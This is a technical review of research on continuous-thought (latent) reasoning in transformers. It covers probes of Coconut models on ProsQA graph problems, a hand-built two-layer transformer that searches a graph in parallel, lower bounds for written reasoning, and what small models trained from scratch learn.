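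A chain of thoughts counts as breadth-first search only if each new set of candidates comes from following the graph's arrows from the previous set, including arrows that lead nowhere useful, such as the one from fompus to yerpus. Later thoughts and the answer must also use the candidates. The number of arrows followed per thought matters less, since one thought could advance by two.

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a single thought holds several search frontiers at once. They prove that a two-layer transformer can search a graph this way, and compare thoughts to superposed quantum states and written words to collapsed ones.

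### What Coconut names when it has to speak early

Hao and colleagues based the claim on their probe that makes a GPT-2 Coconut model stop its latent phase early and continue in words. Because the model trained in stages, after one thought it should begin with the second step of the solution, which in Tom's case is "Every terpus is a brimpus". The probe measures the probability of each category name after "Every". Aswal and colleagues write this as a product over the tokens $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ of the name:

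$$P_k(v) = \prod_i p(\tau_i \mid \text{question}, z_1, \dots, z_k, \text{Every}, \tau_1, \dots, \tau_{i-1})$$

After one thought, the relevant names are the entity's children, the nodes one arrow away. After two, they are its grandchildren. Hao and colleagues interpret each probability as a value, the model's estimate of how likely the node is to lead to the right answer.

The main example concerns Alex, who has four children in the graph: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, "lempus" had the highest value, 0.33. After two, "rorpus", a child of grimpus, had the highest, 0.87. The model's written answers fit these values. When it began writing after one thought, its route ended at an irrelevant node, but after two thoughts it solved the problem. A model that reasoned entirely in words reached a dead end and then invented the statement "Every yumpus is a rempus".

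Hao and colleagues conclude that Coconut does not search greedily, because a greedy search would have chosen lempus and continued to its children.

They also added up the values of the top one, two and three candidates across the test set. After the first thought, the three totals differed clearly, so the second and third candidates had noticeable probability. After the second thought, the totals were closer together. The researchers see this as a shift from broad exploration to a more focused search.

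To explain why delaying a choice might help, they compared each node's value with its height, its distance from a leaf (a node with no outgoing arrows). The model judged nodes near the leaves more accurately, giving high values to those that led to the target and low values to the others. Its values for higher nodes were more ambiguous. On this account, a model that waits can choose among nodes that are easier to judge. (The paper defines height as the longest distance to a leaf in one place and the shortest in another. For terpus, the longest is 3 and the shortest is 1.)

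### Do the probabilities show a search?

The argument from these results to a breadth-first search needs four premises:

1. After each thought, several candidates have substantial probability.
2. The thoughts themselves hold those candidates.
3. The model finds later candidates by following arrows from the earlier ones.
4. The answer depends on the candidates.

The evidence that a thought holds several candidates is stronger for the first thought than for the second. In the Alex example, "rorpus" has a probability of 0.87 after the second thought, which leaves at most 0.13 for everything else. Aswal and colleagues repeated the measurement on their own Coconut model and argue that a superposition must include wrong candidates as well as right ones. In their results, the total probability of the candidates closely tracked the probability of those that led to the target, which suggests that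 wrong candidates received little. A thought could still hold several right candidates, since the average ProsQA problem has 1.6 shortest routes.

Even a wide spread wouldn't show that the thought holds the candidates, because the model can still attend to the question. After the first thought forms, the model makes at least three more passes before it names a category: one with the thought as input, one for the closing marker and one for "Every". It could retrieve Alex's children from the question in any of these passes.

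Projecting the thoughts directly gives a different result. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did this with a fine-tuned GPT-2 Coconut model, the final answer ranked above the neighbouring nodes from the start. Projection can miss part of a vector, so the thoughts may also have encoded the neighbours, but the forced-speech probe cannot establish that they did.

A simpler explanation for the move from children to grandchildren is that Coconut's training schedule requires it. The model is trained to write text that starts with a node one arrow from the entity after one thought, and two arrows away after two thoughts. Any model that learned this would show the same progression, however it found the nodes. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control trained on this schedule without feeding anything back into the model.

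A sensible ranking of the candidates does not require a search either. Cheng and Zhang found that in ProsQA's graphs, the children that lead to the right answer tend to have fewer incoming arrows and more outgoing ones than the other children. A model could use these counts to favour the right child without following a route.

The change from "lempus" to "rorpus" rules out the possibility that the model committed to lempus in its first thought. But it doesn't show that this thought also held grimpus. The model may have found rorpus during a later pass by attending to the question again, perhaps working backwards from the two options at the end.

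Working backwards would also explain the result about height. In Tom's problem, brimpus leads directly to lempus, which is one of the options, so judging brimpus takes one statement, while judging terpus takes two. Almost any way of solving the problem would make nodes near the options easier to judge, so this result does not favour breadth-first search over other methods.

The forced-speech results also provide no evidence that the answer depends on the candidates. Fine-tuned Coconut models rarely change their ProsQA answers when they have no continuous thoughts.

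### Counting candidates in arithmetic

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, looked for parallel search in arithmetic, where Coconut relies more on its thoughts. They first had to change the training because the standard model, when given fewer thoughts than usual, often went straight to the answer instead of writing the remaining steps. Mixing examples from earlier training stages into the later ones fixed this and raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k-Aug from 34.1% to 41.1%.

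The researchers then gave the model between one and five thoughts and had it finish each problem in words 100 times, sampling each token according to its probability. For comparison, they replaced the thoughts with written steps, always choosing the most probable token, and began sampling only after those steps. The table shows the average number of different results in the 100 attempts.

| Thoughts or written steps before sampling | Next steps after thoughts | Next steps after writing | Final answers after thoughts | Final answers after writing |
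|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 28.4 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 3.3 | 25.5 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 21.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 2.0 | 17.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 1.4 |

Thoughts leave many more options open than written steps do, and some of these options are useful. After one thought, at least one of the 100 answers was correct for 82.3% of problems, compared with 62.2% after one written step. But the model was no better at choosing among the options. Its most common answer was correct about as often after one thought (44.2%) as after one written step (44.1%), and less often after five thoughts (39.4%) than after five written steps (43.6%).

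Cui and colleagues argue that a true breadth-first search would accumulate possibilities, so they take the falling counts as evidence of "implicit pruning". This criterion is too strict, because the frontier of a breadth-first search can shrink. In Tom's problem, it shrinks from four nodes to one at the last step. Only the set of all nodes reached so far can never shrink.

The high counts are also weak evidence for superposition. A school arithmetic problem rarely has 20 sensible next steps, so most of the sampled steps are probably mistakes. If a thought represents 40 imprecisely, the model may sometimes write 44 or 4 instead, so counting different results cannot show whether the thought holds several candidates or one imprecise number.

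### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A more direct test changes the graph or the candidates and checks whether later thoughts change to match. Cheng and Zhang did this with small models trained from scratch on an extended version of ProsQA. They swapped the destinations of two arrows equally far from the start, one on the route to the right answer and the other on a matching route to the wrong answer. The swap reverses the correct answer without changing the names, the order of the statements or the number of arrows at each node. They then copied one thought from the run on the altered problem into the run on the original and let the model compute the remaining thoughts and the answer.

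If the model searches outward, an exchange near the start should affect the answer through an early thought, and a more distant one only through a later thought. A model that works out the answer at once and then carries it along would show no such delay. Cheng and Zhang saw the delay most clearly in a model that has to answer without access to the question, so its thought vectors must contain everything the answer needs.

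However, a model that followed only the correct route, one arrow at a time, would show the same delay. A researcher could test whether a thought holds several candidates by copying in a thought whose candidates lead to different places. Tom's problem also mentions Davis, who is a shumpus and a fompus. The researcher could ask the same question about Davis, copy the model's first thought from that run into Tom's run, and make the model produce text after its second thought.

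| What the model does with Davis's first thought | Names that should become more likely after "Every" |
|---|---|
| Follows both candidates | rempus, yimpus, timpus, boompus and rorpus (from shumpus), and yerpus (from fompus) |
| Follows only the leading candidate | names from shumpus or from fompus, but not both |
| Ignores it and consults the question about Tom | none; the model still names the children of terpus |

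Shumpus leads to scrompus, one of the two options, so a trained model may favour some of its children. Fompus leads only to yerpus, which is a dead end. If yerpus became even slightly more likely along with the children of shumpus, the model would have followed both candidates, shumpus and fompus.

If nothing changed, the thought might still have held both, because the model could have taken Tom's categories from its hidden states at the opening marker, where Liang and Pan's arithmetic models computed their first intermediate result. The researcher would therefore have to replace those states as well.

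## How a two-layer transformer can search a graph in parallel

Experiments on trained models cannot settle whether one vector can carry a whole search, because a given model may never have learned to do it. Zhu and colleagues instead give a proof in which they set every weight of the two-layer transformer by hand. The proof covers any graph up to a fixed size.

### The problem and the lemma

The task is directed reachability, the problem underlying ProsQA. Given a graph with *n* nodes and *m* arrows, the model has to name which of two candidate nodes can be reached from the starting node, called the root.

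Each node is a single token. The prompt starts with a marker, then lists the arrows in any order, using three tokens for each: the source, the target and a marker that ends the arrow. It ends with a question marker, the two candidates, a marker that starts the reasoning, and the root. A prompt with *m* arrows has 3*m* + 6 tokens.

Let $u_v$ be the embedding of node *v*, and let $V_c$ be the set of nodes within *c* arrows of the root, including the root itself. The central lemma states that, with suitable weights, thought *c* is

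$$z_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

The proof assumes that the node embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The thought is the sum of the embeddings of all nodes reached so far, divided by the square root of their number, $|V_c|$, so that it also has length 1. Its dot product with the embedding $u_v$ of a node $v$ is then $1/\sqrt{|V_c|}$ if the node has been reached and 0 otherwise.

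The set is cumulative. A node two arrows from the root enters at the second thought and stays in every later one, so a single thought can hold several search frontiers.

The proof is by induction. Thought 0 is the embedding of the root, which is the last token of the prompt, so the lemma holds at the start. The inductive step is to find weights for which one pass through the model turns $z_c$ into $z_{c+1}$.

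### Layer one puts each arrow in one place

An arrow's source and target are at different positions in the prompt. The first layer copies both to the position of the arrow's end marker, so the second layer can match the source and retrieve the target from the same position.

To make room for the copies, Zhu and colleagues divide each vector into four blocks. The "content" block holds the token's own embedding, two "buffers" start out empty, and the last block holds a code for the position. Five attention heads fill the buffers:

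- At each arrow marker, one head copies the token two places back (the source) into the first buffer, and another copies the token one place back (the target) into the second.
- At the reasoning marker, two heads copy the two candidates into the second buffer.
- At the answer marker, which follows the last thought, one head copies that thought into the first buffer.

Each head should act at only one kind of token, but attention weights always add up to 1, so an idle head has to attend to something. The construction sends idle heads to the very first token, from which they copy nothing. A head that acts at token type *x* and looks back $\ell$ places gives position *j* the following score from position *i*:

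$$\eta \left( p_i \cdot p_{j+\ell} \;+\; \xi\, (\bar{u}_x \cdot h_i)\,(p_1 \cdot p_j) \right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the code for position *i*, $h_i$ is the vector at that position, $\bar{u}_x$ is the sum of all token embeddings except that of *x*, and $\eta$ and $\xi$ are large constants. If the token at *i* is of type *x*, the second term is zero and the score peaks $\ell$ places back, at $j = i - \ell$. For any other token, the second term dominates, so the score peaks at position 1.

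The position codes are the sine and cosine waves of the original transformer. Shifting a code by $\ell$ places is a fixed rotation, so one matrix works at every position and for prompts of different lengths. An appendix adapts the heads to rotary position embeddings, which Llama models use.

### Layer two follows the arrows

The second layer needs only one head. At thought *c*, the query is the thought's content, and the key at each arrow marker is the source stored there, multiplied by a constant $\tau$. The score of an arrow from *s* to *t* is therefore

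$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{3\,|V_c|}} \;\text{ if } s \in V_c, \qquad 0 \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

(The 3 appears because the marker now holds three embeddings, its own and those of the two ends, and normalisation has scaled the whole to length 1.) With a large enough $\tau$, nearly all the attention is split equally among the arrows that start at a node in the thought. The head retrieves the targets of these arrows and adds them to the thought, which keeps its old nodes. One pass therefore follows every arrow out of every node already reached.

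The result isn't yet the next thought. Nodes reached by several arrows weigh more than others, and since softmax never gives exactly zero, every other position has contributed a trace of noise. The feed-forward part of the layer, or MLP, corrects both problems by applying a threshold $\varepsilon$ to the vector *h* that comes out of the attention step:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_v \mathbb{1}[\,u_v \cdot h \ge \varepsilon\,]\; u_v$$

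A node whose weight is at least $\varepsilon$ gets a weight of 1, and all others get 0. Normalisation then divides the vector by its length, which gives $z_{c+1}$.

The published threshold, 1/(4*n*), is slightly too high for dense graphs. The proof bounds a new node's weight using the number of nodes the arrows lead to, but attention splits its weight among the arrows themselves, which can be far more numerous. Once more than about 2.3*n* arrows leave the reached nodes, a node with a single incoming arrow can fall below the threshold and never enter the thought. Lowering the threshold to 1/(4*n*²) fixes the proof, because no graph has more than *n*² arrows, and a larger $\tau$ keeps the noise below the new threshold. ProsQA's graphs average 1.6 arrows per node, so the original threshold would be low enough for a typical one.

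### A graph with five arrows

An example graph has root r and the arrows r→a, r→b, a→c, b→c and b→d. The candidates are d and x, and no arrow leads to x.

Thought 0 is the embedding of r. Two arrows start at r, and each gets half the attention, so the transformer adds a and b to the thought with a weight of 0.289 each, while r has a weight of 1. After thresholding and normalisation, thought 1 is (r + a + b)/√3, in which each node has a weight of 0.577.

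All five arrows start at a node in thought 1, so each now gets a fifth of the attention. If $\tau$ is 30, for example, each arrow scores 10 and gets about 22,000 times as much attention as a position that doesn't match. The table shows how the weights change through the second pass, leaving out the noise.

| Node | Weight in thought 1 | Added by attention | Total | Weight in thought 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
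| r | 0.577 | 0 | 0.577 | 0.447 |
| a | 0.577 | 0.115 | 0.693 | 0.447 |
| b | 0.577 | 0.115 | 0.693 | 0.447 |
| c | 0 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.447 |
| d | 0 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.447 |
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two arrows lead to c, so attention adds twice as much of c as of d. The threshold removes the difference, and thought 2 is (r + a + b + c + d)/√5. Its dot product is 0.447 with d and 0 with x, which is already enough to answer the question. No arrow leads to a new node, so a third thought would be identical to the second, and extra thoughts would not change the answer.

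The model still has to turn this into a word. If it simply projected thought 2 onto the vocabulary, five nodes would tie for first place. The answer marker therefore combines the last thought, which layer one copied into its buffer, with the two candidates, which it fetches from the reasoning marker in layer two. After *C* thoughts, its final vector is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_C|+5}} \left( u_{c_1} + u_{c_2} + u_A + \sum_{v \in V_C} u_v \right)$$

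where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the candidates and $u_A$ is the embedding of the answer marker. The candidate within reach appears twice in this sum, and everything else appears once. In the example, d scores 2/√10 = 0.632, while x, the other four nodes and the marker itself all score 0.316. In keeping with their quantum analogy, Zhu and colleagues call this step a measurement, but it is an ordinary comparison of dot products and leaves the thought unchanged.

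All four meanings of "encode" apply to this hand-built model. Vocabulary projection shows exactly the reached nodes, so the thoughts are readable and superposed. They are needed, because the answer marker has no other information about which candidate the root can reach. They are also causal. If thought 1 were replaced with the embedding of a alone, thought 2 would contain only a and c, no later thought would contain d, and the two candidates would tie. A trained model running the same algorithm should fail the same way under this edit.

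### The same graph in words

A model that writes its reasoning has to name one node at a time. If it starts with a, it can only go to c, which has no outgoing arrows. It then has to return to the root, try b, and go from there to d. Zhu and colleagues describe written reasoning as either a greedy search, which may end at c, or a depth-first search that backtracks.

A third option, in writing, is to list the nodes level by level (a, b, c, d). That takes four tokens, compared with two thoughts, and the gap grows quickly with branching. In a tree where every node has two outgoing arrows, 2,046 nodes lie within ten arrows of the root, and ten thoughts cover them all.

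The difference comes from how much information each step can pass on. Naming one of 1,000 nodes takes about 10 bits, whereas recording which nodes have been reached takes 1,000 bits. Each continuous thought in this construction passes on the whole record.

Words are at a disadvantage to continuous thoughts only while the model has to find the right branch. A model that already knew the route would lose nothing by writing it out, since "b, d" is only two tokens. If the graph has no branches, words need not be at a disadvantage. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, study a related task called pointer chasing, where each item points to just one next item. They show that the number of written tokens the task requires grows with the length of the chain, not with the size of the input.

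### What the theorem proves

The theorem fixes a maximum sequence length and a maximum number of nodes. Within those limits, a two-layer transformer with one fixed set of weights outputs the correct candidate for every directed graph, root and pair of candidates. This holds when exactly one candidate is reachable from the root and the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter *D*, which is the number of arrows on the longest shortest path between any two nodes. In practice, the model needs as many thoughts as there are arrows between the root and the correct candidate, so about *D* are always enough.

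For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite the best result then known for written reasoning in transformers with a constant number of layers. That method solves the problem in O(*n*²) steps, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than the square of the number of nodes, *n*. Since *D* is always smaller than *n*, continuous thoughts seem to have a large advantage.

But both figures are upper bounds. The second comes from a known method of reasoning in words, and a better method might need far fewer steps. The paper acknowledges this. Proving a strict separation would require a lower bound for written reasoning, which the paper leaves to future work.

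### Lower bounds for written reasoning

Tomlinson and colleagues later proved a lower bound for reachability, using a simplified model of a transformer called a BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle). Wherever the input is split in two, a BAPO can carry over only a summary of *a* bits and the contents of *b* tokens from the first part to produce the next token. If *a* and *b* stay constant as the graph grows, a BAPO that solves reachability through written reasoning needs a number of tokens at least proportional to *m*, the number of arrows in the graph.

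The proof builds pairs of graphs that the BAPO cannot distinguish. With more than $2^a$ different first parts, two must share the same summary. The proof adds the same decoy arrows to both graphs so that the few tokens the BAPO retrieves are the same in each. The BAPO therefore writes the same next token for both graphs, although their correct answers differ. Tomlinson and colleagues extend this to every step of the chain by adding more decoys for each token the BAPO writes. A short chain leaves enough room for these decoys, so the BAPO writes the same reasoning for both graphs and gets one answer wrong.

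For a more realistic version of the BAPO, they also give a method that needs at most O(*n*²) tokens. The two bounds match in dense graphs, where *m* is close to *n*². In sparse graphs like ProsQA's, the number of tokens needed could be anywhere between *n* and *n*².

Comparing this lower bound with the *D* thoughts doesn't establish a strict gap, because the two results rest on incompatible assumptions. To form thought 2 in the worked example, the second layer draws on all five arrows at once, and in a larger graph it may draw on thousands. If the list of arrows is cut in the middle, the information that has to cross the cut can be as large as the set of reached nodes. The lower bound applies only to models with constant bandwidth, which couldn't run the construction. The same problem arises with bounds for hard attention, such as those in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention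 Transformers* (2025). In hard attention, a head selects positions outright instead of spreading its weight.

Written reasoning could also take far fewer than *n*² steps if it had the wide embeddings and broad attention that the construction assumes. One head could average the embeddings of all nodes written so far, which rebuilds the sum in the lemma within a single pass. A later layer could then find an arrow from a node in this set to a node outside it, and the model would write the outside node. Each node is written at most once, so about *n* tokens suffice. Under the same assumptions, then, the known methods take about *n* steps with written reasoning and *D* with continuous thoughts. The difference is large for a bushy graph but negligible for a long thin one.

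In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) compare the two kinds of reasoning under the same limit on width. They treat a problem as a network of small calculations in which some results feed into others. Written reasoning can do one calculation per token, so the number of steps grows with the network's size, while continuous thoughts can complete a whole level at a time, so the number of steps grows with its depth.

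Their strict result concerns $\mathsf{TC}^k$, the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with depth about $\log^k n$ and size polynomial in *n*, where *n* is now the length of the input. A model with $\log^k n$ continuous thoughts can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^k$, while a model with the same number of written tokens can solve no problems outside $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$. Continuous thoughts therefore let a model solve more problems if the two classes differ, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

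Reachability is known to lie in $\mathsf{TC}^1$, so about log *n* continuous thoughts are enough to solve it, which can be far fewer than *D*. One method is to record which *pairs* of nodes are connected and double the length of the known connections at each step. About log *n* written tokens are not enough unless reachability also lies in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which would be very surprising.

| Form of reasoning | Steps for reachability | Conditions |
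|---|---|---|
| Thoughts, Zhu and colleagues | about *D* are enough | two layers, width proportional to the vocabulary |
| Thoughts, from Xu and Sato | about log *n* are enough | width polynomial in the input, a separate model for each input size |
| Words, best result cited by Zhu and colleagues | O(*n*²) are enough | constant number of layers |
| Words, Tomlinson and colleagues | at least proportional to *m* | constant bandwidth |
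| Words, from Xu and Sato | more than about log *n* | reachability lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |

Xu and Sato also show that written reasoning can estimate the number of solutions to some problems by sampling tokens at random, whereas deterministic continuous thoughts have no efficient way to make these estimates.

Evidence from large models is compatible with the lower bound but cannot confirm it. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens used by OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.2 grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, and that tight limits on reasoning length caused failures. A model trained to write more concisely might have solved the same problems with fewer tokens.

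### What the construction costs

The largest drawback is how wide the vectors must be. Perpendicular embeddings require at least one dimension per token in the vocabulary, and the content block and two buffers each need that many. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the vectors would need more than 150,000 dimensions instead of 768. Zhu and colleagues point out that the blocks could share a smaller space if their directions were almost perpendicular, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

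A rough calculation suggests that a 768-dimensional thought could hold the nodes of a small graph. The dot product of two random directions in 768 dimensions has a typical size of about 0.036. In a thought that holds *k* nodes, each one gives a signal of $1/\sqrt{k}$, while a node outside the set gives interference of about 0.036 whatever *k* is. The nine nodes within reach in the ProsQA problem about Tom would each give a signal of 0.333, more than nine times the interference. With 85 nodes, the signal falls to 0.108, only three times the interference, and a threshold would start to misclassify nodes. The real limit could be lower because trained embeddings are not random, and similar names may have similar embeddings.

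Attention also has to become sharper as the search spreads. The score of a matching arrow is $\tau/\sqrt{3|V_c|}$, which shrinks as nodes join the thought. $\tau$ must grow a little faster than the square root of the number of nodes to keep the noise down, which is why the theorem fixes a maximum size in advance.

Some parts of the design differ from the models in the experiments. The MLP uses an all-or-nothing threshold, whose slope is zero almost everywhere and so provides almost no gradient for training, while GPT-2 uses a smooth function. The MLP's output also replaces the vector, whereas GPT-2 would add the two. Every node is one token, while some names in ProsQA take several. An ordinary network with smooth functions could approximate most of this design. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies whether training finds such a solution for the same problem and prompt format.

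The thought also doesn't encode how the search reached each node. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a superposition of search traces, but the lemma gives only a sum of nodes. If the arrow b→d in the worked example became a→d, the only route to d would now run through a, but thoughts 1 and 2 would stay the same. Reading both thoughts perfectly would show that d is two arrows from the root, but not which node lies between them.

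Someone who has the question can recover the route by finding an arrow into d whose source is in thought 1, then an arrow from the root to that source. The model could do the same if it had to write out its reasoning afterwards, which would take about as many steps as the search itself. The construction doesn't require this, because the answer depends only on whether d is in the set.

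## What small transformers trained from scratch learn to encode

Zhu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from random weights to see whether ordinary training produces anything like their hand-built search. These models solve almost every problem. Their first thoughts hold several branches at once, but the later ones look less like the hand-built search.

The models follow GPT-2's design, with two layers, eight attention heads and vectors of 768 numbers. They were trained on the 14,785 ProsQA problems whose solutions take three or four arrows, with another 419 for testing. Every node is a single token, as in the proof. At stage *i* of training, the model produces *i* thoughts and then must name the *i*th node on the route to the answer. In the last stage, it must name the answer.

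Guessing between the two candidates gives 50% accuracy. Two-layer models without reasoning and two-layer models with written reasoning both score about 75%, and a 12-layer model with written reasoning reaches 83%.

The written-reasoning models had a hard task, however. Their training examples showed only the correct route, not the search that finds it, so they had to pick the right branch at once. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that two-layer transformers can learn a full depth-first search, including dead ends and backtracking, when the training examples write out the whole search. The 75% is therefore a fair figure for models that imitate written solutions, but models that write out their searches might do much better, though they would use more tokens.

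### What the thoughts hold, step by step

An attention map from one of the trained models shows that its first layer copies arrows, as the hand-built model's first layer does. To test whether the second layer also follows every arrow from the nodes already reached, Zhu and colleagues measured how much of its attention each arrow receives while the model produces a thought. They summed the attention over eight heads, so the total is 8. They also took the dot product of each thought with each node's embedding. The dot products below are averages over three training runs, which gave very similar results.

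| | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention per unreachable arrow | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Attention per reachable arrow | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Attention per frontier arrow | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Attention per arrow on the correct route | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |
| Dot product, unreachable nodes | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
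| Dot product, reachable nodes | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Dot product, frontier nodes | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| Dot product, nodes on the correct route | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

An arrow is reachable if it can be reached within the number of steps taken so far. The first thought fits the theory well. A reachable arrow gets about 50 times as much attention as an unreachable one, and the thought points towards all the root's children, only modestly more towards the correct one.

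By the fourth thought, a reachable arrow gets only 2.4 times as much attention as an unreachable one, while the arrow on the correct route gets more than seven times as much as the average reachable arrow. Nodes from earlier steps also lose weight, whereas the hand-built model keeps them at full weight. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the frontier gains weight because training rewards the model for naming a frontier node at each step, and that the correct node gets extra weight because it always appears in the training examples.

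The averages understate this narrowing because the frontier row includes the correct node. If a frontier had four nodes, one of them on the correct route, the other three would have to average 4.7 in the first thought, 1.8 in the second, 0.7 in the third and −0.1 in the fourth to match the table. The last figure is about what an unreachable node gets. Real frontiers vary in size, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the superposition is broad at first and nearly gone by the end.

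Some narrowing is expected because, in a four-step problem, the correct node at the fourth thought is the answer, and the prompt lists both candidate answers before the thoughts begin. The model can therefore favour a node simply because it is a candidate the search has reached.

### Training on random frontier nodes

The extra weight on the correct route could come from the training examples, in which the target at every stage is a node on that route. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a variant in which the target at stage *i* is a random node exactly *i* arrows from the root. In Tom's problem, the first target would be "terpus" half the time and "dumpus" the other half, although only "terpus" leads to the answer.

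This variant also reached near-perfect accuracy, and its thoughts had a similar pattern of dot products. The standard version kept wrong branches even though its intermediate stages never name one, so the model does not need training to name wrong branches in order to keep them. The random version also favoured the correct route, so the model does not favour that route only because the intermediate stages name it. The random version's preference presumably comes from the last stage, where it has to give the answer, or from regularities in the graphs.

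The similarity is less surprising because training on random targets rewards an even spread over the frontier, and so does standard training on correct targets while the model cannot tell which branch leads to the answer. A model that could look far enough ahead to rule out "dumpus" would do better under standard training by dropping it.

### A mathematical account of the training

In *Emergence of Superposition*, the same team analyses how a simplified two-layer model arrives at such thoughts. The analysis follows one number, μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to arrows that start at nodes it contains. If node *v* has weight $\lambda_v$ in the current thought (zero if it is absent), its weight in the next thought is

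$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u$$

Each node keeps its old weight and gains μ times the total weight of the nodes with arrows to it. For any positive μ, the next thought contains exactly the nodes reached so far plus those one arrow further on.

The five-arrow graph from the hand-built example shows what μ does. Its arrows are r→a, r→b, a→c, b→c and b→d, and no arrow leads to x. After one step, r, a and b each have a weight of 1/√3. In the next thought, c has a weight of 2μ/√3, because two arrows lead to it, and d has a weight of μ/√3. The table shows the prediction probabilities that softmax produces from the weights.

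| μ | r | a | b | c | d | x | Ratio of c to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 12.6% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 12.6% | 7.1% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 79.2% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 18 |

At μ = 0, the model cannot distinguish the reachable node *d* from the unreachable node *x*. At μ = 5, it puts nearly all its probability on *c*, only because *c* has more incoming arrows. If the answer is *d*, μ near 1 works much better than either.

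Training finds such a value by itself under the standard loss, which rewards only the correct next node. The analysis shows that μ changes at a rate proportional to

$$d_\star - F(\mu)$$

where $d_\star$ is the number of arrows from nodes in the current thought to the correct next node. $F(\mu)$ is the average of this number over all nodes, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. Raising μ shifts probability towards well-connected nodes, so *F* rises with μ, and μ stops growing when *F* reaches $d_\star$.

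In the example, *d* has one such arrow and *c* has two. *F* rises from 0.79 at μ = 0 to 1.03 at μ = 1, reaching 1 at μ ≈ 0.89. If a model trained on this step alone, with shuffled node names, μ would settle at about 0.89 and the model would favour *c* over *d* by about 1.7 to 1. If *c* were the correct node, $d_\star$ would be 2. *F* is an average that can approach 2 but never reach it, so μ would grow without limit. In general, μ stays bounded when the correct next node has fewer incoming arrows than the best-connected one.

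If the loss instead rewards probability on any reached node, μ keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of training time.

### How well the account fits real training

In an ordinary two-layer model, the team tracked a related quantity, the gap in attention score between frontier arrows and all others. During the first stage, the gap rose for about 125 passes through the data and then levelled off near 60. In a second model, whose loss rewarded probability on any frontier node, the gap rose faster and was still climbing after 150 passes. Both results match the prediction.

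Most of the learning also happened in the first stage. After it, the model needed far fewer passes to learn the second thought, and its preference for frontier arrows extended to third and fourth thoughts before it had been trained to use more than two. This suggests the model learned a general step of following arrows rather than a separate procedure for each distance.

The evidence linking a bounded μ to superposition is weaker. If a growing μ makes a model commit to well-connected nodes, the second model should have lost its superposition, but it answered 99.0% of the test problems correctly, compared with 96.2% for the model with the standard loss. The earlier variant with random frontier nodes also kept several candidates. A bound on μ may help, but a model evidently doesn't need one to solve the task.

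One reason may be that the analysis uses linear attention, which lets the total amount of attention grow with μ. Real transformers use softmax attention, where the total is fixed. When r, a and b have equal weights, all five arrows in the example get equal shares of attention, so *c* receives twice as much as *d* however large the scores are. High scores are a problem only when the nodes in the thought have unequal weights, because softmax then exaggerates the differences. With softmax attention, a score gap of 60 would make a model almost completely ignore the lower-scoring arrows, but it would not necessarily make the model choose between *c* and *d*.

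The analysis also simplifies the model by training only the second layer's attention, assuming the first layer already copies the arrows, and leaving out the feed-forward part. It uses one μ for all nodes and gives arrows from other nodes a score of zero. It starts each stage with a thought that already holds every reached node in equal amounts. In the example with μ = 1, however, the next thought holds twice as much of a, b and c as of r and d, and the simplified model has no threshold to even them out. The theory therefore better explains how an even superposition can lead to the next set of nodes than why a real model would have one.

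### Removing the thoughts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the thoughts, which attention scores and dot products do not show. They trained small models from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary, then removed the thoughts. A two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%.

The researchers also projected the model's continuous thoughts onto the vocabulary. In four-step problems, the correct next node usually had the highest probability, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. A model that had first learned to solve the task with written reasoning showed a similar pattern, with slightly more probability on the correct node. Learning to write out steps therefore does not by itself prevent superposition, at least in a model this small.

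The drop to 13.8% is strong evidence that the model needs its thoughts, but the size of the drop is misleading. A model that knew nothing about the graph could still score 50% by guessing between the two candidates. Wrong guesses about the route therefore can't account for all the errors, and the model probably often names neither candidate.

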